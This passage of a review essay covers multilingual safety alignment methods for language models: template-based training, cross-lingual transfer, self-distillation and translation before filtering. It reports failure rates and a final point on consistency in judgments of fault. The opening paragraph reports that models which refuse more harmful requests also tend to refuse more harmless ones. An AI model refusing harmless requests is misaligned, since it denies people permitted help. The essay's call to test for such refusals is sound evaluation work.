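Krasnodębska and colleagues report that multilingual training can improve safety without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. But the preferred answer to every harmful request in their data was a refusal, and a low rate of harmful answers does not show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. *PowerBench* reviews earlier benchmarks in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Any method for reducing harmful answers therefore also needs to be tested for needless refusals in the same languages.

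*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes such a check, using harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The paper uses templates to expand safety training to many languages, which should cost less than writing every example separately. Some of the benefit extended to languages left out of that training. For the open model Apertus, the failure rate on one test fell from 22.1% to 0% in Basque and from 16.7% to 0% in Armenian. For a Llama model, it fell from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque. If such results hold more widely, developers won't need separate safety data for each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

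Other methods try to reuse what a model learned in a well-resourced language. *Who Bridges Safety?* trains the shared pathways with matching examples in two languages. On both models tested, this gave the lowest average rate of harmful answers among the methods compared, and it changed relatively few parameters. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains on 2,800 queries translated into ten languages and needs no answers from outside the model. This avoids having to write them, but a model that learns from its own answers may repeat its own mistakes.

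*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes further approaches, including training that narrows the gap between languages in how a model's answers are scored. A simpler option is to translate every request into English before checking it, which requires no new safety training but may lose or change the user's intent. That risk is especially serious for judgments of fault, as the interpreter's "I dropped her" showed in the Northern California police case.

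All these methods target harmful requests, and some use English or another well-resourced language as the standard for the rest. That is reasonable when the English refusal is plainly correct. In family disputes, the same approach could make a model's verdicts consistent by applying the norms of English texts in every language. Developers who want consistent judgments of fault would do better to start by training for consistency on the facts, such as who did what, what they knew and what they could have prevented. Those should stay the same across languages, even if communities disagree about which verdict they support.
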